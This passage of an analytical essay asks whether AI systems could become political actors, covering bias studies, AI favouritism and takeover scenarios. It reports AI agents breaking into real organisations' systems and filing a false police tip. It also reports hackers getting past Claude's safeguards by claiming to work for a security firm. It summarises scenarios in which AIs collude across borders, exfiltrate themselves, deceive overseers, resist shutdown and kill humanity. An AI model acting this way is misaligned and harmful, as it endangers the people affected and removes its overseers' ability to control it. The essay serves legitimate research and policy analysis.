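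This also makes it unclear which entity would be the actor. The four incidents comprised seven runs, each by a single copy of a model working in isolation. Four of those copies separately attacked the same company. The copies had no procedure for adopting a common policy, and each campaign ended when its run did. By Erskine's five features, the copies of Claude in these tests were less of a unit than the G7, whose members meet. An AI system with a lasting memory, or a team of agents that makes joint decisions, would come closer.

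### Influence

Current systems have the least trouble with this test. Mythos 5 uploaded a package that fifteen computer systems installed, and it got into a security company's database through one of them. The model was only doing an exercise, so a system trying to do damage could presumably have done more.

In a larger case in September 2025, hackers used Claude for espionage against 30 organisations worldwide. Anthropic linked the campaign to China. CircleID reported that roughly 80–90% of the work took place without direct human control, though only a handful of the break-ins succeeded. That figure measures how much of the work the AI did, not how much it decided. The hackers wanted the information, and they got around Claude's safeguards by telling it that it worked for a cybersecurity company. If China gained from the operation, analysts would be right to attribute the gain to China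 rather than to Claude.

By comparison, the Philadelphia tip had no effect on the murder case, because the website marked it as spam and it never reached investigators. It had more effect on politics. Anthropic briefed the White House on the incidents that involved government agencies, and critics of the company gained a memorable example. These cases show that AI systems have influence, which an actor must have. But influence without a goal behind it is little evidence of an actor, since an earthquake can also change what a government does.

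### Recognition

American law generally does not treat AI systems as persons, and Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI. Both laws also rule it out for animals and parts of the natural world. Such laws would be an obstacle to proposals like Salib and Goldstein's to let AIs own property and sue.

The false tip shows that the law does not provide for an AI that acts. Geo News points out that Pennsylvania makes it a crime to knowingly give the police false information, but the law applies to "a person". It also concerns people who know they have no information, and it is unclear how a court would decide what Haiku 4.5 knew.

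Officials have so far addressed AI companies rather than their systems. Philadelphia's police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable, a complaint only Anthropic could answer. A Federal Trade Commission spokesman demanded that AI companies disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. When an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian health data portal, the case crossed a border and involved a government website, so it was a chance to treat an AI agent as a party in world politics. But OpenAI, the agent's American maker, apologised for it.

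Albania seems to have gone much further. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would help rid public contracts of corruption. Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the government's website for public services. In a later interview quoted in Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), Rama said that technology has no friends, doesn't accept coffee and isn't afraid of reprisals, which matters in what he called a country of cousins.

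On 18 September, an avatar in traditional costume appeared on the screens of the Albanian parliament. "I may not be human, but I am constitutional," it told the lawmakers, according to the German broadcaster DW. Opposition members shouted and banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

Legally, Diella's appointment was more modest than it looked. Tirana Times reported that the presidential decree naming Rama prime minister also gave him direct responsibility for Diella. Because Rama is formally responsible for every decision Diella makes, Diella hardly holds an office beyond the title.

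Diella's later history mostly concerns the people around it. The actor Anila Bisha sued the government for €1 million for using her face and voice for the avatar. DW reported that she had signed a contract in December 2024 letting the government use them for the chatbot for one year, but she says nobody told her they would be used for the minister. The government denies misusing her likeness. In early 2026, a court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed the lawsuit to proceed. Diella also faced a constitutional challenge, which Startmag expected to be decided on 2 June.

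IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors have accused senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. The tenders did not include Diella's own development. By August 2026, almost a year after Diella's appointment, the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

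Rama called Diella an "instrument" of artificial intelligence at the United Nations that September, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). That is probably the most accurate description of it so far. Other governments deal with Rama, and nobody needs to know about any goals Diella might have to predict what Albania will do.

People also recognize machines as actors so readily that recognition proves little. Erskine recounts a military test of a robot that cleared landmines by stepping on them. It lost one leg after another and kept dragging itself forward until the colonel in charge stopped the test because he found it inhumane. Like the Pope, Erskine worries that treating machines as actors obscures human responsibility. An Albanian official could, for example, blame Diella for a corrupt contract.

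### The verdict on each mark

| Mark | Today's AI systems | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Goals of its own | Signs of them in case studies and experiments; none found in the four break-ins | An unassigned goal that a system pursues for months and across different tasks |
| Autonomy | Many hours of work without supervision, but on computers that others control | A system that pays for its own computing and keeps running after its maker tries to stop it |
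| Resources and influence | Clear influence, no resources of their own | Money or computers that a system can use against its owner's wishes |
| Recognition | A title in Albania; elsewhere, officials deal with the makers | A government that negotiates with an AI system because its maker can't speak for it |

No system in these cases has all four marks of an actor, and different systems have different marks. Diella has a title but hardly any influence. Mythos 5 broke into real organisations, but it had no standing with anyone and, as far as investigators can tell, no aim except to finish its exercise.

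If the AI agent in the Chinese power grid resembled Mythos 5, it would therefore be carrying out a task that someone at the American company had given it, using methods nobody there had approved. Beijing could reasonably accuse the company of negligence, but the agent would not yet be a separate party that Beijing could bargain with.

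## Whether AI systems take after their makers or after each other

A human–AI division would require AI systems from different companies and countries to side with each other, which doesn't follow from a system having all four marks of an actor. Siding is harder to observe than a break-in, so researchers have instead measured whether models' answers match the opinions of the companies and countries they come from, how similar models from different makers are, and whether models choose work by other AIs over work by people.

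### Similarity, favouritism and solidarity

These experiments are easy to overinterpret because similarity between AI systems can be mistaken for solidarity. AI systems are similar if they give the same answers or prefer the same outcomes. They show favouritism if they rate AIs or their work above equally good humans or their work. An AI system shows solidarity only if it makes a sacrifice, such as failing at its task or disobeying its owner, to help another system because that system is an AI.

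Suppose a Chinese AI system guards the power grid that the American AI agent breaks into. If the two are similar, the guard may predict the intruder's next move well. If the guard favours AI-written text, it may trust the intruder's polished request for access over a Chinese engineer's hurried warning. The guard would show solidarity only if it disobeyed its owner and let the intruder in because it recognized the intruder as another AI.

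Similarity doesn't imply favouritism, since two generals who studied the same textbooks may think alike and have no regard for each other. Favouritism doesn't imply solidarity either. A manager who prefers job applications in a familiar style will not necessarily risk her own job for the applicants. Solidarity can also exist without similarity, as it did when the United States and the Soviet Union allied against Nazi Germany.

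### Political opinions

Models' political judgments differ by country. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 politicians, activists and other public figures, in as many of the six official UN languages as each model supported. They then showed each model its own description in a new conversation and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale, how favourably the writer seemed to regard the person. They used this indirect method because a model's answers to direct political questions can change with the wording.

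American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese, which were more favourable to Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Soviet leaders. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the maker, because the same model's assessments of people also varied with the language. But Buyl and colleagues also found differences when they grouped the models by region across all languages, the largest being between models from Arab countries and all the others.

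Models from the same country differed too. Google's Gemini preferred figures associated with equality and the environment, while Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, preferred those associated with national sovereignty. In China, Baidu's model was more favourable to central planning than Alibaba's Qwen, perhaps because Baidu mainly serves the domestic market. So if models take after their makers, they may take after the company that built them rather than its country.

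Buyl and colleagues could not identify the causes, because companies disclose little about how they build their models. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) looked for a cause in the training process. During pre-training, a model learns to predict text, much of it from the internet. During post-training, the company teaches it to answer questions and behave as the company wants. Bladon and Bent compared seven small models, four Chinese and three Western, before and after post-training.

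They gave the models short accounts of disputes between two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and the other country shoots it down. The models had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. The main results use the 31 scenarios, out of 79, in which the answers to these two questions were usually consistent. The score for China is

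log P(model chooses China) − log P(model chooses the other country)

averaged over scenarios and opponents. Zero is neutral, and a score of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour.

Before post-training, Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral, with a score of −0.15. Afterwards it scored 2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 for China. All three Western models moved away from China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. Seven coin tosses would give a result at least this lopsided one time in eight, so the count alone is weak evidence. A test that includes the size of each shift gives stronger evidence (p = 0.032), but seven models is a very small sample, and only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

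The Chinese models also differed in which countries they favoured China against. Qwen favoured China most strongly against Japan and the United States (4.39 and 4.34) and much less against Venezuela and Indonesia (1.11 and 0.78), which looks a little like Huntington's kin-country rallying. Yi, from 01.AI, favoured China only against the United States, and Baichuan's model only against Venezuela and Indonesia.

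The clearest national difference concerns subjects that the Chinese government censors. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, most of them from 2023. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, while the others refused 0–2.8% of the time. Some answers were also false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

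All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models. The gap between Chinese and foreign models shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so poor technology is unlikely to explain it. The Chinese model that refused least often was the only one released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu stress that they observed a pattern but didn't prove that regulation caused it.

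A refusal of this kind is a sign that Beijing controls the model's answers, not that the model shares Beijing's views. But control may matter more than views in a conflict. If Beijing can decide how a model answers questions about Liu Xiaobo, it may also be able to decide whom the model serves, whatever answers the model would give without that control.

### Ethics and foreign policy

Chinese models look much less Chinese on uncensored subjects. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models 19 items from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world how justifiable they consider things like divorce, euthanasia and the death penalty. They compared the models' answers with those of 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American participants using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of ratings have the same pattern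 and about 0 if their patterns are unrelated.

On average, the models' similarity to Americans was 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people. The gap was nearly the same for American models (about 0.315) and Chinese ones (about 0.285). Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling a model that it was a Chinese national, changed the gap only slightly.

Haslett and colleagues repeated the comparison with a 36-item questionnaire on moral values such as loyalty and purity. The models again answered more like Americans, and the maker's country had no detectable effect on this. But the questionnaire separates the two populations poorly. The average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese participants' answers. The World Values Survey result is therefore more informative, although it covers only 19 of the survey's 290 questions and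 leaves out five models that refused to answer some of them.

These results count against Berggruen and Gardels' expectation that AI will take on the outlook of the civilization it comes from. They are compatible with Pan and Xu's results, because Chinese regulators check answers to politically sensitive questions most carefully, and companies have much less to fear from what their models say about topics such as divorce.

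Foreign policy lies somewhere in between. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to rate two routine but useful proposals from 0 to 100, a shared platform for customs and one for reporting cyberattacks. Only the name of the foreign power supporting each proposal changed. The table shows how many points a model took off when that power was China or Russia instead of the United States, with and without having to give a reason.

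| Model | China, score only | China, with a reason | Russia, score only | Russia, with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 12.0 | 17.3 | 16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 17.5 | 18.1 | 15.1 | 22.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.1 | 15.8 | 48.8 | 32.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.4 | 13.3 | 4.2 | 27.0 |

DeepSeek marked China down about as much as GPT-5 did when it had to explain its scores. When it gave only a number, it scored all the sponsors about equally, which made it look like a Chinese exception to an American pattern. Its explanations suggest that the lower scores were partly predictions of whether a proposal would succeed. One explanation, for instance, was that Russian support might undermine other countries' trust, which is a reasonable forecast and doesn't require any dislike of Russia.

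The exact figures are uncertain because each combination of policy and sponsor had only ten runs. Still, a model that marks down proposals from its maker's government is poor evidence of national loyalty. The agreement among the four models isn't evidence of loyalty to other AIs either, since it concerned governments and no AI stood to gain.

### The influence of training data

Models may agree across borders because they have learned from much of the same text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *State media control influences large language models* how this shared text can carry a government's views into models it doesn't control. They looked for text from news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected in the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training models. They found it in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times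 as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents were on known government or news sites, so most of this text had spread elsewhere.

Waight and colleagues then trained Llama 2, a model from the American company Meta, further on state-scripted articles. After only 6,400 of them, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news articles on similar events had a weaker effect. Waight and colleagues also found that the answers of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026) reported the same difference in *Fortune* for the newer GPT-4o and Claude Opus.

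This is compatible with Bladon and Bent's results, although they attribute national bias to post-training. Before post-training, the models they tested were mostly near neutral when asked in English, but all seven moved somewhat towards China when asked in Chinese, by between 0.06 and 0.81. Both stages of training can therefore matter. An American model that repeats Beijing's position in Chinese may have learned it from the web, without its maker teaching it that position and without any bias towards Chinese AI.

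### Similar answers from different companies

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim about resemblance. It compares more than 70 models on 100 requests, drawn from a collection of about 26,000 real requests that have many possible good answers, such as requests for slogans or stories. The study converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar these lists were.

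The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, so it was barely more similar to the Chinese model than to the American one. Asked to advertise an iPhone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of them compared it to a river.

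Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers lack a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1 to 0.2. But two answers to the same request naturally share a subject, a format and some vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the bottom of Jiang and colleagues' range.

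A smaller effect remained. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, while answers to the same request in Jiang and colleagues' data did so roughly two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river, though time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 subjects they tried. All 15 models came from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, so this test can't show whether newer Chinese models give the same answers.

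It is also unclear how alike people's answers would be, because writers have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but they suspected that an AI had written most of them. Without that comparison, the results can't show that AIs resemble one another more than people do.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies in different countries may use similar training data, some of it generated by other companies' models. If so, a Chinese model could sound like GPT-4o because it was trained on GPT-4o's answers. That resemblance would not show whose side the model would take.

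Shared goals would matter more for a human–AI division than shared metaphors. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models for consistent preferences. They drew pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, which ranged from getting a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property, and made each model choose one outcome from each pair. They then assigned every outcome x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which reflects how much the choices varied. The probability that a model prefers x to y is

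P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If x is worth one unit more than y and each has a variance of 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The choices of larger models fitted this formula better. Their preferences were also seldom circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. For the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed such a loop. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems of their own and don't just repeat scattered opinions. They also examine how far the preferences of different models converge.

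Consistent answers do not show that a model will act on them, especially when the prompt forces it to pick A or B. Even models whose values really converged could come into conflict. Mazeika and colleagues report cases in which AIs valued themselves above humans. If an American and a Chinese model each valued its own survival most, they would share a preference but could still fight over the computers both needed to survive.

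### A preference for AI-written text

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, tested for favouritism more directly. They adapted a Swedish experiment in which employers received equivalent job applications with Swedish-sounding or Arab-sounding names. In their version, a model had to recommend one of two products. Both descriptions were of the same item, but a person had written one and an AI the other, and the prompt didn't identify the writers. They showed each pair in both orders, because some models tend to pick whatever comes first.

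*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyses data from the study, whose final version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. The data cover five models from four companies. Each model chose the product described by GPT-4 over the one described by a human 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. One of the five was Alibaba's Qwen, so a Chinese model preferred an American model's descriptions to human ones.

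Of these results, this one comes closest to showing a divide between humans and AI regardless of nationality. But in the 2024 version of Laurito and colleagues' experiments with scientific abstracts, human judges also chose GPT-4's abstracts more often than the originals, so the models may have chosen them because they were better written. The product descriptions are stronger evidence of bias because people did not share the models' preference.

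Żatuchin wanted to know whether models particularly liked their own text. Let yᵢⱼ be the share of choices in which model j preferred text written by model i to the human text. Żatuchin's equation is

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ × (1 if i and j are the same model, otherwise 0) + error

Here μ is the overall level, aᵢ is the models' general tendency to choose model i's writing, bⱼ is model j's general tendency to choose AI writing, and γ is the bonus a model gives its own text. For products, films and scientific papers together, γ was 0.019, or about two percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.046. A bonus of five points would almost certainly have shown up in the data. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI describes brands and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but anyone can check the calculation against the public data.

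Familiarity is a plausible reason for this shared taste. Żatuchin cites Wataoka and colleagues, who found that AI judges gave higher marks to text they could easily predict, whoever had written it. If models learn from similar data, one model's writing will be easy for the others to predict. Żatuchin also cites Chen and colleagues, who rewrote competing answers in a single style and reduced the judges' preference for their own answers by a third to a half.

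All five models in Żatuchin's data date from 2024 or earlier. The newer work Żatuchin reviews has mixed results. In a 2026 comparison of 20 AI judges by Yang and colleagues, eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. Other 2026 experiments found that models gave others in the same family, such as different versions of GPT, a bonus of about 3 to 12 points. Such favouritism would strengthen divisions between companies rather than unite AIs against humans.

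When a model picks the product with the AI-written description, the human seller who used AI to write it benefits, so the bias currently favours people who write with AI over people who don't. Laurito and colleagues warn that paying for AI could become a kind of tax on doing business. The bias would favour AIs if they ran their own businesses, as Salib and Goldstein's proposal would allow. Even then, an AI that preferred to buy from other AIs might never give up anything for their sake.

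### How to test for solidarity

Prompts can easily make a model appear loyal. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), researchers told models to answer as Chinese patriots, and the models' judgments of disputes shifted towards China, often dramatically. Telling a model that it belongs to a community of mistreated AIs could have a similar effect. Models can also write as members of a group without being prompted to. According to *Large language models act as if they are part of a group* (Savcisens, 2025), many models reproduce human "us versus them" thinking, probably because it is common in their training data.

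Anthropic's case studies include a model protecting another model, but this shows solidarity with AIs only if the model would have done less for a person in the same position.

A convincing experiment would make AI agents choose between their country and other AI agents. Suppose an American company's AI agent is repairing a database for an American employer and has just enough computing time to meet its deadline. It receives a request for some of that time from someone who will otherwise lose months of work. The researchers vary whether the request comes from a person or an AI agent, and whether it comes from the United States or China. The agent's instructions don't mention loyalty. Chinese agents with Chinese employers take the same test.

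The table gives invented rates of helping for the American agent, to show what each kind of loyalty would look like.

| Who asks for help | If the agent favours its country | If the agent favours AIs |
|---|---|---|
| American person | 60% | 20% |
| American AI | 60% | 60% |
| Chinese person | 20% | 20% |
| Chinese AI | 20% | 60% |

The most revealing comparison is between the American person and the Chinese AI. An agent that helped both American and Chinese AIs more than it helped people would be following a human–AI line. One that helped only American AIs might just be loyal to its country or its maker. Researchers could estimate these effects together, much as political scientists tested Huntington's theory:

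log-odds of helping = a + b × (an AI asks) + c × (same country) + d × (same company)

If AIs favour one another as AIs, b should be positive even after c and d account for loyalty to a country or company.

The requests would need identical wording, with the labels "person" and "AI" assigned at random, so that a familiar style couldn't explain the result. The test should also include an ordinary computer program that is about to lose its data, because a careful agent may want to save anything valuable. The agents would also have to believe that they would really lose something by helping. Claude Mythos 5 treated the real internet as a simulation, and an agent that thinks it is in a simulation has no reason to think it gives up anything by being generous.

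Adding models would help more than running more trials on the same few. Żatuchin calculated that, in a similar design, eight models with 200 trials per combination would detect a five-point effect about as often as five models with 3,000. The models should come from several companies in each country, so that researchers can tell, for example, whether a model favors China in general or only Alibaba, the company that made it.

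A harder version would let an American and a Chinese agent talk first and promise to help each other at their employers' expense, then give each a chance to betray the other. The two countries' AIs make a similar deal, on a far larger scale, in the scenario *AI 2027*. Even two AIs that agreed on everything could fail this test, because each would face the commitment problem that keeps states from trusting one another.

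## What published scenarios say about who sides with whom

Experiments have not yet shown whether an American and a Chinese AI would make a deal at their owners' expense. Expectations about this come mostly from scenarios, detailed stories about possible futures. Most begin with states and companies using AI they own as a tool. In these scenarios, AI becomes a side of its own only if its owners lose control of it, and who sides with whom then depends on whether AIs can make deals with one another.

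### A single ruler

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. A singleton could be a world government, a dictator or an AI, as long as it can prevent any threat to its own position. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the first project to build an AI far more intelligent than people might gain a large enough lead to form a singleton. If AI goes from human level to far beyond it in days, rivals can't catch up, but if this takes several years, they could copy or steal what the leader has built.

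A fault line would be unlikely under a singleton, a single power that controls the world. People might hate an AI that ruled them, but no independent power would be left to side with them.

In March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office brought together about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives in Ottawa. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the five scenarios the group discussed. In one of them, "Hyperpower", humans stay in charge. A single government or company controls an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work, and uses it to build even better AI and to sabotage competitors.

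The Canadian participants reacted very differently to the same technology depending on which country owned it. When the United States had the only ASI, they saw serious dangers, including a nuclear attack by a rival that feared being left behind, but also possible benefits. When China had it, they identified no benefits, and some called it the worst thing that could happen. They regarded the United States as Canada's ally, although some thought that if the alliance weakened, Canada could only hope to be on the United States' good side.

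### States and companies as owners

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) wrote eight scenarios for RAND in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. They reviewed existing research, drafted some scenarios, discussed them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them. They looked for the outcomes with the largest effects rather than the most likely ones.

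The framework combines two ways of developing AGI with four outcomes. Either one actor is far ahead or several are in a close race. The four outcomes are that AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development stops.

| Scenario | Main parties | Assumption that carries the result |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The United States and its allies against China and Russia | The allies jointly deny their rivals chips, and AI stays under control |
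| Cold War 2 | The United States against China | AGI is too expensive for almost everyone else |
| The Wild Frontier | States, companies, criminals and political radicals | AGI is cheap and easy to copy |
| The Corked Bottle | The United States and China, under a treaty that both evade | An early accident frightens governments into an agreement |
| The New '90s | The United States, far ahead of everyone else | It hardly needs other countries to build AGI and can keep AGI from its rivals |
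| Authoritarian Advantage | China and its partners against a weakened United States | AGI suits authoritarian governments better |
| The AGI Coup | A coalition of AGIs that dominates humans | AGIs can collude and overthrow governments |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | China against the United States | China believes that if it falls behind, it will never catch up |

States are the main parties in six of the eight scenarios, partly because the framework sorts outcomes by how they affect the United States and its adversaries. Pavel and colleagues mention a fifth possible outcome, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain power over the rest of the world, but they don't give it a scenario. European governments that lost access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026 might find this outcome the most relevant.

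In "Authoritarian Advantage", AI advisers that Pavel and colleagues describe as "inherently loyal and presumably truthful" tell a dictator what human subordinates would be afraid to say. "The AGI Coup" requires AI to be disloyal. Whether AI helps the Chinese government or overthrows it in these scenarios therefore depends on an assumption about AI's loyalty, not on anything about China.

Companies become the dominant parties in one version of CIGI's "Hypercompetition" scenario. Two American companies, two Chinese ones and one from another country each control an ASI. A chief executive and a few colleagues are in charge of each, and governments either leave the companies alone or come under their control. This could happen only if governments failed to take over the companies before they built an ASI. In the other version, the American and Chinese governments take over the companies, and each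 government controls an ASI in something like a new Cold War.

Events in 2026 fit the second version better. The US government made Anthropic withdraw its best models with a single order, but it has never had to give such an order to a company with an artificial superintelligence.

### When owners lose control

Cass-Beggs and da Mota built their scenarios from three variables: the rate of AI progress (five options), whether people can reliably control the AI, and whether there are one, two or many leading developers. From the 30 possible combinations, they chose those that raised the most neglected security problems. Control determines whether AI is an instrument or a party in its own right. Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that people could control an ASI, at least one built by 2030, but they included scenarios in which people do, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

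The cases seen so far fall between full control of AI and no control. Claude Mythos 5 broke into real organisations' computers while still trying to finish its assigned task, so it was neither obedient nor acting as an independent power.

In CIGI's "Rogue ASI" scenario, the AI has its own goals but at first needs people to pursue them. It pays, threatens or persuades people to work for it, and may invent weapons that help its human allies defeat their enemies. It also tries to convince people that rival AIs are dangerous and must be shut down. If that fails, it may make a deal with those rivals. Some humans and AIs are therefore on the same side at first, and a clear human–AI division appears only once the AI has robots and factories and no longer needs people.

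Cass-Beggs and da Mota treat one rogue ASI and several rogue ASIs as the same scenario because they think humans lose either way. That grouping makes sense for a government that wants to prevent the disaster. But if several rogue ASIs fought one another, the sides would not simply be humans and AIs.

"The AGI Coup" is RAND's version of a loss of control. Companies and armed forces hand over more and more work to AGIs because those that hesitate fall behind. The AGIs begin to pursue their own goals, coordinate with one another, and become so essential that people can't turn them off. Pavel and colleagues list four assumptions behind this:

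1. Capable AIs can develop goals that conflict with human interests.
2. Human oversight and technical safeguards fail to stop them.
3. AGIs can and will collude effectively.
4. Together, they can overthrow governments and other existing powers.

Under the third assumption, the AGIs form a single side. Pavel and colleagues cite early work suggesting that language models could collude, but say their scenario assumes collusion on a greater scale than existing research has shown. They don't try to explain how the coup would happen. They add that people might hand over authority voluntarily, in which case AGIs could displace humans without cooperating with each other.

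### A deal between American and Chinese AIs

The best-known account of AIs working together across borders is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). They wanted to predict events as accurately as possible, and drew on trends in AI, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The scenario centers on OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese competitor.

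In the scenario "AI 2027", a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By September 2027, its Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human and has long-term goals that conflict with the company's. Agent-4 is now a separate side, even though it runs on OpenBrain's computers and still appears to work for the company. The story splits into two versions when people at OpenBrain find evidence of what Agent-4 is doing.

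In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps going because it fears losing to China. Agent-4 builds a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, and the United States and China arm themselves with the help of their AIs. The American and Chinese AIs then propose a peace treaty under which a new AI, Consensus-1, will replace them both. They design it to pursue a compromise between their own goals, while people believe it will keep the peace for everyone's benefit. In 2030, Consensus-1 kills humanity with biological weapons.

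This ending divides humans from AIs without requiring the AIs to feel any solidarity. Each AI makes the deal because it expects to gain more than it would from fighting. They avoid the commitment problem by building a successor, Consensus-1, that carries out the agreement, so neither has to trust the other's later promises. The ending depends on two AIs from rival countries being able to check what they are building together while their owners can't. If the AIs couldn't check it either, each would have to worry that the other had secretly designed Consensus-1 to serve only itself.

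In the "slowdown" ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds an AI that obeys its overseers. The Chinese AI, which is still misaligned, betrays its government in a deal with the American side, which promises it resources in space. So even within the same story, being an AI doesn't determine whom a system helps.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) changes two main assumptions of *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario also from the AI Futures Project, and the sides that form are quite different. OpenBrain now has two American competitors only a month behind it, and Agent-4 takes steps to survive before anyone can shut it down.

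Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. At DeepCent, the copy allies with the company's own AI, Deep-1, and the two combine hundreds of thousands of copies into one interdependent system so that neither can cheat the other. Meanwhile, the US government orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, a competitor's AI, to test each other. Elara-3 concludes that Agent-4 is working against humans, while Agent-4 tries to cast suspicion on Elara-3. After Washington orders a shutdown, Agent-4 releases itself onto the internet and contacts leaders in several dozen countries. It tells them that the United States wants to dominate the world and offers to help them catch up.

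In the scenario, an American AI allies with a Chinese one against another American AI, and seeks help from human governments that fear the United States. This resembles Pakistan's support for insurgents in Kashmir more than a war between humans and machines. The rebellious AI exploits existing divisions because it needs computers, and governments have many. According to a reader's comment, the scenario also includes a treaty that an AI called Consensus-1 enforces.

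### American officials and a rogue AI

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play senior US officials responding to a scenario. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise called "Robot Insurgency". Of the 50 participants across the four runs, 17 were current or former US government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

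The game began after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. If China was responsible, the players would have treated the attack as an act of war and prepared to block Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, the players wanted China to join a broad coalition. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They could not mobilize against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so their choice of ally depended on identifying the attacker.

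A week later in the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading around the world and had begun taking over factories. All four groups said that cooperation with other countries, including China, was vital, and wanted to set up a back channel to Beijing before any real crisis. But they also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the attack. Some wanted to learn more about the AI's motives so they could communicate with it, which is how governments normally approach a new party.

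The exercise shows that American officials and analysts can see a rogue AI as a reason to work with China, but not that they would work with China in a real crisis, when proof might take months and some officials would suspect that China had released the AI on purpose. Nobody played the Chinese government, which would also have to judge whether Washington had released the AI on purpose.

### The sides compared

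| Result | Where it appears | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Existing states dominate | Six of RAND's scenarios; the state version of "Hypercompetition" | AI obeys its owners, or governments stop AGI before it arrives |
| Companies dominate | The company version of "Hypercompetition"; in part, "The Wild Frontier" | Governments can't take over the companies or stop AGI from spreading |
| AIs act as one party | "The AGI Coup"; the race ending of *AI 2027* | AIs from different makers can make deals and keep them |
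| AIs act as many | *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*; possibly "Rogue ASI" | Several powerful AIs have different goals, and none is far ahead |
| Humans split over AI | The Ottawa workshop's discussions | Opinions about AI outweigh other loyalties |

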